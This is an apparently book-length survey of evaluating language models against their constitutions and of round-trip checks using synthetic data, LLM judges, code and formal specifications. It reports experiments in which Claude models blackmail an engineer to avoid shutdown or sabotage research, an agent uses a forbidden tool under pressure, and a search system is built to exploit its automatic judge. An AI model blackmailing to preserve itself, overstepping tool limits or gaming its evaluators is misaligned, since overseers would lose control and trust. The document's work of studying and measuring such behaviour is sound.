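*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction. It splits three documents into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from an earlier Anthropic constitution, and 23 from Google DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. A model writes prompts to test each statement, the model under test answers them, and a judge that is given the statement marks each answer as compliant or not. In a prompt testing "be rationally optimistic", for example, a student who has failed an exam asks for encouragement. GPT-4.1 failed by making unrealistic guarantees.

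The main measure is *three-way consistency*, which requires a developer's document, its model's answers and the same model's judgments to agree. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These scores are not a ranking of the developers, because each model was tested on different rules.

Ahmed and colleagues present this as a minimum standard, which makes sense because a model that breaks its developer's rules by its own reading of them has a problem however the rules should be read. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model that takes "rationally optimistic" to mean "cheerful" will approve its own cheerful answers. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three developers gave similar scores, which suggests that models didn't simply favor their own answers, but all three judges could share a misreading. While the researchers were building the test, GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts,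 answered them and rated the answers, so the test probably misses problems that GPT-4.1 wouldn't identify.

Low scores can also mislead. Under one statement in the Model Spec, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm, but give only generic advice and add a disclaimer about its lack of training. Judges applied this literally and marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, though the explanations arguably served the statement's purpose. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since CPR would have prevented harm.

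In another version of the check, the judge doesn't see the principles. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful advice. Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote answers in character for the small models to learn from, and the small models then wrote about their own new characters as further training data. Finally, a separate classifier learned to name the persona behind an answer.

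The researchers then tried to make the models drop their personas. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply to a user in its usual helpful style, and the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more." The classifier still identified the persona, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Trained personas also generally persisted better than personas that came only from a prompt when the models were told to stop role-playing.

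So the training had a lasting effect that a reader could detect without access to the constitutions. But the reader only had to choose among 11 candidates, several of which have an obvious style. Maiya and colleagues note that their training changes the manner of an answer more than its content. In one example, five personas refuse, in very different tones, to say where to buy steroids. A classifier could recognize the "flourishing" persona from its earnest tone even in an answer that avoids the hard truths its constitution favors.

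In another test, the models had to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and GLM predicted the trait from the answer. After training on the "loving" constitution, the average rank correlation between the three models' preferences among about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. However, all three had been trained on answers that GLM wrote, so GLM may only have been detecting its own version of a loving answer. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judgments may make their evaluation circular and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

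### Judges who read the rules differently

Judges from different developers can also disagree about what a rule requires. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated scenarios that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50%. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received OpenAI's complete Model Spec and judged 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models.

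Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, compared with about 51% if they had flagged answers at random at those rates. Fleiss' kappa for all three judges, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they examined came from different readings of the Model Spec and few from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude, also a judge, rated it noncompliant on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. In another case, a model explained how banks assess loans. Claude rated the answer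 compliant, but o3 rated it noncompliant because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. No judge was always the strict one, so adjusting for each judge's average severity wouldn't remove the disagreement.

Some scenarios may not have a compliant answer. Under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions but also restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from somebody planning harm, a judge can fault a model either for answering or for refusing. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by checking where OpenAI's models disagreed. By majority vote of the judges, all five models failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 0.7% of low-disagreement ones.

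When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others offered no alternative. The judges marked all the answers as compliant, so the label doesn't distinguish helpful refusals from unhelpful ones.

### Recognizing a principle, acting on it and acting because of it

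Suppose a constitution tells a model not to help anyone exceed the safe daily dose of a medicine. The model *recognizes* the principle if it can tell that recommending a fifth gram of paracetamol in a day would break it. It *acts on* the principle if it refuses to recommend the fifth gram. It *acts because of* the principle if it refuses because the dose would exceed the safe limit. Such a model should also refuse an overdose of ibuprofen, but agree to another dose of paracetamol for a patient who has had only one gram. A test that includes only paracetamol overdoses can't establish this third property, because a model that refuses every request containing the word "paracetamol" would also pass.

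*ConstitutionEval*, a set of questions in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), tests recognition. Given the constitution, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly, while small models trained for the study scored near 67%. The 98.3% score is compatible with the disagreements among the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study, because the *ConstitutionEval* questions have settled answers and that study's scenarios force values to conflict.

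*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tests whether models follow them in adversarial conversations over several turns. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that newer Claude models, trained on the constitution, were much less likely to break the rules than older ones. The newer models also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the constitution.

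A model can follow a document that its developer didn't write. *BMMS* (2026) tested several models on the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%, but two models with no connection to OpenAI violated only 22.0% and 23.2%, presumably because of other safety training. A judge could correctly recover the Model Spec's rules from these two models' answers but would be wrong to conclude that the document had produced their behavior.

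*Constitutional Adherence* describes Anthropic's own evaluation, which is designed to distinguish following the constitution from generic good behavior. An investigator model is briefed on 40 areas where the constitution calls for something different from what a generically well-behaved model would do. It builds scenarios that force the model being tested to choose between the two behaviors, and each conversation is scored from −3 to +3. Compliance in these cases is better evidence that the constitution made a difference, for the same reason that close rivals make a better test of a description. But the model could still have learned the right answers from examples without learning the principle behind them.

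### Training on actions and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared what models learn from different kinds of training data. They tested Claude models in fictional scenarios where the model could escape a problem by acting unethically. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has evidence of his affair that it could use to blackmail him. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

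The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant turned down the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in these transcripts too, but it reasoned about its values more often. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%. A judge who checked only whether the assistant turned down the unethical option would have scored both sets perfectly.

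This improvement was still on cases that resembled the test and didn't carry over to separate automated audits of the model's behavior. In a much smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no temptation of its own to resist. With 3 million tokens of this data, Sonnet 4 did as well on the original test as with 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and did better on the audit. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

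Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail was close to zero. In situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who relied on the blackmail score would have overestimated how well Sonnet 4.5 followed the principles behind the test.

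Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Such transfer is hard to explain if a model has only memorized the right responses. Kutasov and colleagues also report that models that recalled the constitution better gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, and they conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized it. This correlation is weaker evidence than the transfer because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more documents could improve both recall and behavior even if neither affects the other. In addition, the "reasons" in the training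 data are explanations written for users, and a model that gives good explanations may not base its decisions on them.

Two further results suggest that the models had only partly adopted the principles. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although a principle against sabotage should apply under any name. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. A model can answer the second question just by knowing what the constitution says about Claude.

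## Synthetic evaluation data: recovering the label an item was written for

When Ahmed and colleagues tested models against written rules, a model also wrote the test prompts. Developers now often use models to write test items, because a model can write a thousand in the time a person needs for a few. In this description-first loop, the label may be the correct answer to a question or the behavior that a scenario should provoke. The developer can keep only the items from which a model recovers the label.

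As the example of the angry but polite emails showed, such a filter can pass wrong labels and favor easy items. It can also pass items unlike anything a real user would write.

### Questions written to fit an answer

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used this check to make training data for models that answer questions about a text. Their procedure has four steps:

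1. A model picks a short answer $A$ from a passage $C$.
2. A second model reads $C$ and $A$ and writes a question $Q$.
3. A third model reads $C$ and $Q$ and finds an answer $A'$.
4. If $A'$ is the same as $A$, the question stays in the dataset.

For example, the first model picked "1903" from a passage about baseball, and the second wrote the question "when did the red sox first go to the world series". The third model answered "1903", so the question was kept.

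Alberti and colleagues ran this on 8 million passages, once with models trained on the SQuAD2 dataset and once with models trained on Natural Questions. The filter kept 2.4 million questions from the first run and 3.2 million from the second. In a sample the researchers read, 39% of the 46 questions that had passed the filter were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed.

Passing therefore more than doubled the chance that a question was correct, but most of the questions that passed were still wrong. If the sample is representative, the filter also discarded between 38% and 49% of all the correct questions.

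This trade-off can be acceptable for training data. BERT-Large, a language model of the time, improved from 78.7% to 80.1% exact answers on SQuAD2 after training on the filtered questions, and models trained on filtered questions did better than those trained on unfiltered ones. Wrong answers do more damage in a test set, where they cause a model's correct responses to be marked wrong.

In the main experiment, all three models started from BERT and trained on the same dataset, so they could easily share errors. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends checking the data with a different model from the one that will train on it, preferably a stronger one. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the questions and then checked them by answering them a second time, which makes shared errors even more likely.

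### How filtering removes hard cases

Suppose a company wants to test programs that detect angry emails. A model writes 1,000 angry emails. The anger is obvious in 700 and subtle in the other 300 ("Thank you for your fourth apology"). All the labels are correct. The checking model labels 95% of the obvious emails as angry but only 30% of the subtle ones, so the filter keeps 665 obvious emails and 90 subtle ones. Filtering reduces the share of subtle emails from 30% to 12% (90 of 755).

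In general, if a share $h$ of the items is hard, and the filter keeps a share $k_h$ of the hard items and $k_e$ of the others, the hard share afterwards is

$$h' = \frac{h\,k_h}{h\,k_h + (1-h)\,k_e}$$

The company then uses the emails to compare two detectors:

| | Obvious emails detected | Subtle emails detected | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the 755 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 50% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
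| Detector B | 87% | 70% | 81.9% | 85.0% |

Filtering raises both scores and reverses the order. B is better overall because it is much better at subtle anger, but the filter removed most of the subtle emails. The table's scores are also calculated as if the 90 subtle emails that passed were as hard as the 210 that didn't. They are probably easier, so filtering would inflate the scores more than the table shows. The checking model would score 75.5% on the full set and, if it always gives the same answer to the same email, 100% on the filtered set.

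The company can't fix this by putting the discarded emails back, because in practice some of them would have wrong labels.

### Search engines and their judges

The effects of this kind of circularity are best documented in information retrieval, the study of search systems. To compare systems, researchers need queries and judgments of how relevant each passage is to each query. Language models can now write the queries and judge the passages. Many search systems also use language models to rank passages, which is nearly the same task as judging their relevance.

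The case for model judgments is strong. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) examined 77 sets of search results that 19 teams had submitted to TREC, an evaluation series run by the US standards agency NIST. UMBRELA, a tool that uses GPT-4o, graded passages from 0 to 3 for all 301 queries, while NIST's human assessors fully graded 27 queries.

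The human and automatic grades put the systems in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.89. If two rankings disagree on a share $d$ of all pairs of systems, then

$$\tau = 1 - 2d$$

so they disagreed on only about 5% of pairs. Human assessors were stricter, but a judge who is equally lenient with every system doesn't change their order. Having people correct UMBRELA's grades didn't bring the ranking any closer to the human one. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic judgments can replace human ones for comparing systems.

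Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They point out that a high $\tau$ partly reflects weak systems that any judge could recognize. Among the 20 best systems, $\tau$ was only 0.51, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of pairs differently. This matters because researchers who want to show progress have to beat the best systems. They acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be noise, because it rests on 27 queries.

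Clarke and Dietz had also entered a system designed to exploit the automatic judge. It graded passages with GPT-4o and sorted them by grade. It ranked 5th when UMBRELA judged the results and 28th when human assessors did.

They then re-sorted all the submitted results by UMBRELA's grades to simulate every team doing something similar. Among the top 60 systems, $\tau$ fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the human and automatic rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Under UMBRELA's grades, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. The same systems scored 0.68 to 0.72 under human grades.

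This is a worst case, because the same grades both sorted the results and scored them. The re-sorting also improved the results according to the human assessors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) therefore encourages developers to build such judgments into their search systems, but not to evaluate those systems with the same judge.

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, built a reference ranking by sorting passages according to human relevance labels. They compared it with several rankers based on language models and with BM25, a traditional keyword method:

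| Ranking | NDCG with human judgments | NDCG with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5 (a smaller language model) | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini scored both model-based rankers above the ranking that human judgments favored. Gemini's leniency explains part of their higher scores, since BM25 gained about as much. But BM25 stayed well below that ranking while the model-based rankers overtook it, which suggests that they and Gemini judge relevance by similar criteria that differ from people's. The comparison used only Google's language models, so it doesn't show how a judge from another developer would behave.

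Balog and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, and the judge's grades didn't go up. The bias was apparently toward the rankers' choices rather than model-written text.

Earlier studies had found little sign that judges favor systems built on their own model. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports "little to no bias" of this kind, and in *SynDL* (2024), systems based on GPT models didn't rank higher when GPT-4 was the judge. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) found a small preference. GPT-4 gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.032 on one measure and no clear advantage in NDCG.

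General leniency had a much larger effect. Rahmani and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 as the judge added about 0.2 to the NDCG of traditional systems. Scores also tended to be higher on model-written queries than on real ones, perhaps because the model-written ones were easier. They conclude that synthetic data distorts absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons between systems. That conclusion fits the high overall $\tau$ in the TREC study, but not the reversals that Balog and colleagues found.

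Adding human-written material to the test helps only if systems can't guess it. Some evaluations of AI-written reports check for a secret list of facts that human assessors consider important. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their own system the list and the judge's instructions, and it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure, which they don't regard as a real achievement. A system that could predict the list would get the same benefit without any leak, and their system did guess some of the facts.

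Giving a system only the judge's instructions can also make scores uninformative. At TREC 2025, Dietz and colleagues removed citations that failed the automatic judge's test. The automatic score for citation support rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and all their filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate TREC task where people checked the citations, scores for their methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, so people could evidently see differences in quality that the automatic score no longer reflected.

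The design company Canva avoids most of these problems. In a case study in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a model invents a document with chosen properties, other documents that are similar or dissimilar to it, and a query from a user who wants to find the first document again. The correct result is already known, so no judge has to decide what is relevant, and engineers don't have to look at customers' private files. Canva's search system contained no language model, and the company tested promising changes with real users, which could reveal whether the invented queries had been misleading.

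### Queries that give away the answer

A query can retrieve the right passages and still be a poor imitation of what a user would write. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which contains terms the person would probably learn only from the search results. The model's query would still pass a label check, because the technical terms make its topic easier to recognize.

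Ma and colleagues looked for such terms in 77,004 queries that eight models had written on 100 topics. They flagged a term if it was prominent in the relevant documents but appeared neither in the background story nor in any query from people who had read that story. These terms made up 7.4% of the meaningful concepts and occurred in 97 of the topics. Telling the models to avoid unsupported concepts made the terms less common but did not eliminate them. Selecting among the finished queries removed 99% of the flagged terms, partly because the selection used the same definition as the measurement. Human reviewers confirmed only 68% of the flagged terms they checked, even by a relaxed standard.

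The flagged terms explained less than 2% of the variation in overall evaluation results, so unrealistic queries may do little harm when the aim is to compare search engines. They matter more when the aim is to predict how a model will respond to real users.

### From a description of a behavior to a score

Perez and colleagues had models write tests of model behavior in 2022. More recent tools also conduct the tests and score them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that starts from a researcher's description of a behavior. One example is "delusional sycophancy", which includes encouraging a user who believes he can communicate with his pet by telepathy. Bloom has four stages:

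1. A model reads the description and any example conversations, and writes a detailed account of what to measure.
2. A model invents scenarios that might provoke the behavior.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Unlike a reading-test question, a Bloom scenario need not receive the label it was written for, because the model under test may behave well. A low share could therefore mean either that the model lacks the behavior or that the scenarios failed to provoke it.

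To test whether Bloom can detect a behavior that is present, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or increasing cheerfulness. They ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with the same model without the quirk, and repeated this three times. The judge didn't see the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the quirky one.

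This is good evidence that the whole pipeline works when a behavior is strong. However, the instructions that created each quirk used the same description that Bloom received. If the models on both sides applied the same wrong meaning of "flattery", Bloom would still separate the two versions. A behavior that emerged in training, without any written description, might also be harder to provoke.

In a second test, Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 conversations by hand and compared their labels with the judge's scores. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. The researchers had improved the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both. The 40 conversations covered 12 behaviors, or about three each, which is too few to show much about the judge's accuracy on any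 single behavior. The test also doesn't validate the scenarios, because a person can correctly mark a conversation as flattering even if no real user would start one like it.

### Who invents the scenarios

The scenarios depend heavily on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model did. The results also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the cheerful model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, but the gap was about six points when other models did. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

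Comparisons between models were more stable. Four Claude models were tested under many settings for bias toward options associated with themselves. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly all settings, but the order of the other three changed, especially with the amount of reasoning Bloom's own models did.

Filtering can distort these tests as well. The judge also rates whether a scenario is unrealistic or invalid, and whether the model shows signs of detecting the test. In the test of self-favoring, conversations with these faults showed the behavior less often, so removing them slightly raised the measured rate. The higher rate may be more accurate, since a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. But if a model behaves well and also detects many tests, the filter removes some of its genuine good behavior. For this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to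 a companion tool that looks for unexpected behaviors, adds measures to make scenarios more realistic.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) limits the selection effect with quotas. It divides the risks of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, into 16 types. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each type, and GPT-5.4 used them as examples to write 100 more. Claude Opus 4.7 helped score these, and the researchers kept 60 per type, making sure that the selection covered the main ways of failing and that no setting or tool dominated. A quota like this would have kept subtle emails at 30% in the earlier example, but the filter would still have picked the easier ones.

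In one of the resulting 1,072 scenarios, an agent handles a building permit. A summary lists all inspections as complete, but the records show that a fire inspection is still pending. GPT-5.4, playing the user, presses for a quick decision, and the agent closes the permit. The simulated software records that the agent used a forbidden tool, so this part of the result doesn't depend on a judge. The main safety score comes from four model judges, which found that twelve agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of cases on average. One of the judges was GPT-5.4, which had also written the scenarios. The other three make it less likely that the score reflects only GPT-5.4's idea of unsafe behavior, but they can't correct an unrealistic scenario.

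*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) used human reviewers to check its scenarios. Scripts and a Claude model checked them first, and three commercial agents then attempted the tasks. The reviewers read the results alongside each scenario and its supposed correct solution, and rejected scenarios with ambiguous prompts, wrong solutions or unrealistic tools. The developers revised the instructions for generating scenarios over three rounds. A model that only had to recover the intended label could have missed all the faults the reviewers found.

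However, human review may not be an independent check if the reviewers see a model's verdict first. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to go along with a model's answer even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest adding some deliberately false labels to the reviewers' work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

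## Round trips through code and formal specifications

Anyone can run a program, and a proof checker can verify a proof, so a round trip through code doesn't have to rely on a judge's opinion. Researchers can also deliberately introduce errors into programs or specifications, record the changes, and count how many of the faulty versions pass the round trip.

### Scoring a description by running the code

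Allamanis and colleagues call their score *round-trip correctness*. In their experiments, a model describes a short stretch of code from a larger file in at most 128 characters, and then the same model writes new code from that description to replace the original. The researchers dropped about 40% of the stretches because deleting them didn't change any of the project's test results, which meant the tests couldn't judge a replacement.

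On HumanEval, a set of programming problems written by people, seven models' round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their ordinary results. The correlation was the same on ARCADE, a set of data science tasks. DeepSeekCoder-33B solved 75.6% of the HumanEval problems from human instructions and completed 40.2% of the round trips. For PaLM 2-S, the figures were 19.5% and 8.3%, and its own descriptions helped it no more than an empty instruction did.

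The score is therefore a reasonable way to rank models. But the two benchmarks measure how well a model writes code from instructions, so the correlation is not evidence that the descriptions are true. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of an edit that replaced `localhost` with `127.0.0.1`, and one of them added that this would avoid conflicts on a "dual-stacked machine". All three descriptions led back to exactly the same edit, so the score would be 100% whether or not that reason is correct.

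### Copying and silent repair

Here is the hospital's function in full:

```python
def over_limit(doses):
    total = 0
    for dose in doses:
        total = total + dose
    return total > 4000
```

A describer could write, "Set total to 0. For each dose in doses, add dose to total. Return whether total is greater than 4000." Any competent generator can turn this back into the same program, so the description gets a perfect score. But the engineer learns only what she could already see in the code, and not what the 4,000 stands for. Subtracting the score for an empty instruction doesn't fix this, because the copied code helps the generator a great deal. The 128-character limit helps a little, since a long stretch of code won't fit, but this description has only 101 characters.

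A generator can also silently correct a wrong description. Suppose the describer reverses the comparison and writes that the function returns True if the total is *below* 4,000. The generator's input also includes the name `over_limit`, and perhaps the code that opens the drug cabinet only if the function returns False. The generator uses this context to override the description and writes `total > 4000`, and the tests pass. With an empty instruction, it might not have produced the number 4,000, so the false description can score higher than no description.

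The describer can also make the repair. If the real function had a bug and counted only the first ten doses, a describer might still write that it "adds up all the doses", because that is what such a function ought to do. The generator would then write a correct function, which would pass the hospital's three tests because they use at most five doses, even though the description was false of the hospital's actual function. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) says that researchers have deliberately used this tendency to fix buggy code by translating it into another language and back.

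Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, try to measure copying. They have several models write programs from one summary and check how much the programs differ. For $k$ programs $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_k$, the abstraction score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(\hat x_i, \hat x_j)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ averages the similarity of two programs' structure and of their wording. A summary that recites the code leads every generator to nearly the same program, so it scores low. A uselessly vague summary would score high, so the number only means something alongside a separate score for correctness. For that score, SONAR runs the original and the new program on many automatically generated inputs instead of a few fixed tests, which gives it a better chance of catching the ten-dose bug.

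SONAR's conciseness score penalizes statements of purpose, because it counts wording as redundant if a generator can write an equivalent program without it. The sentence about the pharmacy makes up about a third of the hospital summary, and all of it would count as redundant. A true sentence about preventing overdoses would lower the score just as much. Dristi and Dwyer designed the framework for summaries that other models will use, and found that conciseness mostly didn't affect how well those models did their tasks.

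Allamanis and colleagues warned that copying becomes a more serious risk once the score is a training reward. *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write documentation from code and code from documentation. The reward for the documentation is the similarity of the rebuilt code to the original, multiplied by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether the text has the required format. The similarity measure compares the programs' structure, so the model has more reason to describe each step than it would under a test of behavior. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code well, scoring 83.5% on HumanEval, but the reward has no term for whether the documentation is true.

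### Exact inversion

When a round trip through an English description fails, it's hard to tell which half went wrong. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, avoid this problem by replacing the description with compressed data. Run-length encoding, for example, turns "aaab" into (a, 3), (b, 1). Each input has only one correct encoding, so the researchers can grade both halves. If a model encoded "aaab" as (a, 4), (b, 1) and then decoded that as "aaab", the output would match the input, but the encoding would still count as wrong.

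The RoundTripCodeEval benchmark uses four compression algorithms and 250 inputs. A model gets either the encoding or the decoding program and must predict its output, or the output of its inverse, without running any code. The best of 15 open models, QwQ-32B, found the correct run-length encoding within five attempts for 57.6% of inputs. With arithmetic coding, it got 27.6% of the encodings right and 2.3% of the decodings. None of the models produced a correct Huffman encoding, which requires building a tree from symbol frequencies.

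Fine-tuning QwQ-32B on worked examples raised arithmetic encoding to 78.6% and decoding to 30.8%, but Huffman encoding stayed at zero. These models have at most 33 billion parameters and are far behind the current best, so the percentages are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But the uneven results do show that skill in one direction doesn't guarantee skill in the other.

### Putting mistranslations to use

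*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses failed round trips for mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program and check whether their tests detect them. If no test detects a changed version (a *mutant*), the programmers know what kind of test to add. The changes are usually mechanical, such as replacing a plus with a minus. The errors in a program that comes back slightly wrong from a round trip look more like a programmer's misunderstanding.

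In one example, a function that formats comments adds a space unless the text begins with one of a few characters, including an exclamation mark and a colon. The description gave the rule but didn't list the characters, so the generator supplied a hyphen, an equals sign and an asterisk.

The researchers tried this on 40 methods with real bugs. With only four tests, those chosen using round-trip mutants found about 4.3 times as many of the bugs as those chosen using traditional mutants. With 30 tests, the ratio was 1.7. The advantage disappeared as more tests were added, and tests chosen using traditional mutants eventually found 74.5% of the bugs, against 44.6% for round-trip mutants. Many of the round-trip mutants failed the same tests, so detecting them all required few additional tests.

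The experiment also shows that passing a test can be weak evidence that a program is correct. The test suites ran about 90% or more of the code in each method, yet 17.9% of the traditional mutants survived every test. Some of these mutations didn't change what the program does, but others may be errors the tests missed. A rebuilt program with such an error would get a perfect round-trip score.

### Translating a specification back into English

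A formal specification states what a program must guarantee, and a verifier can prove that the program meets it for every input. But the verifier can't check whether the specification describes the intended behavior. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

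Their tool, also called claimcheck, compares a specification with the English requirement behind it. The specification is the text being tested, like the translated questionnaire in back-translation. A describer puts the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a judge compares the two English texts without seeing the specification. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification described the result as `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. The describer correctly reported "all elements except the last one", and the judge spotted the mismatch.

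To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts are program contracts in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and mathematical statements in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In 1,380 pairs, one side has an error, such as a changed number or a negated statement. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still pass verification.

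A judge could do well on such a test just by noticing which texts someone had edited. The researchers therefore also rewrote 1,029 correct specifications without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. They used the Dafny verifier or Lean to prove each rewrite equivalent to its original, except for Isabelle and Rocq, where they used only rules of logic that always preserve meaning.

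The table gives the average of the share of faithful pairs a method accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the describer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. In the single-call methods, Sonnet saw the requirement and the specification together.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Single call, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
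| Round trip, judge also sees the specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Round trip | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because claimcheck's judge had the same list. The round trip still added 4.2 to 6.0 points. The results hardly changed when the researchers left some of the benchmark's rewrites off the list, so the list didn't help merely by naming those rewrites.

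Most of the gain came from accepting more faithful specifications. On Lean, the round trip caught 88.4% of the faulty ones, compared with 95.9% for the single call with the list. If 100 of 1,000 Lean specifications were faulty, the single call would accept about 635 faithful and 4 faulty ones, while the round trip would accept about 787 faithful and 12 faulty ones. The faulty share of accepted specifications would rise from 0.6% to 1.5%. Someone who relies on the check to keep bad specifications out of a safety system might therefore prefer the single call, despite its lower average.

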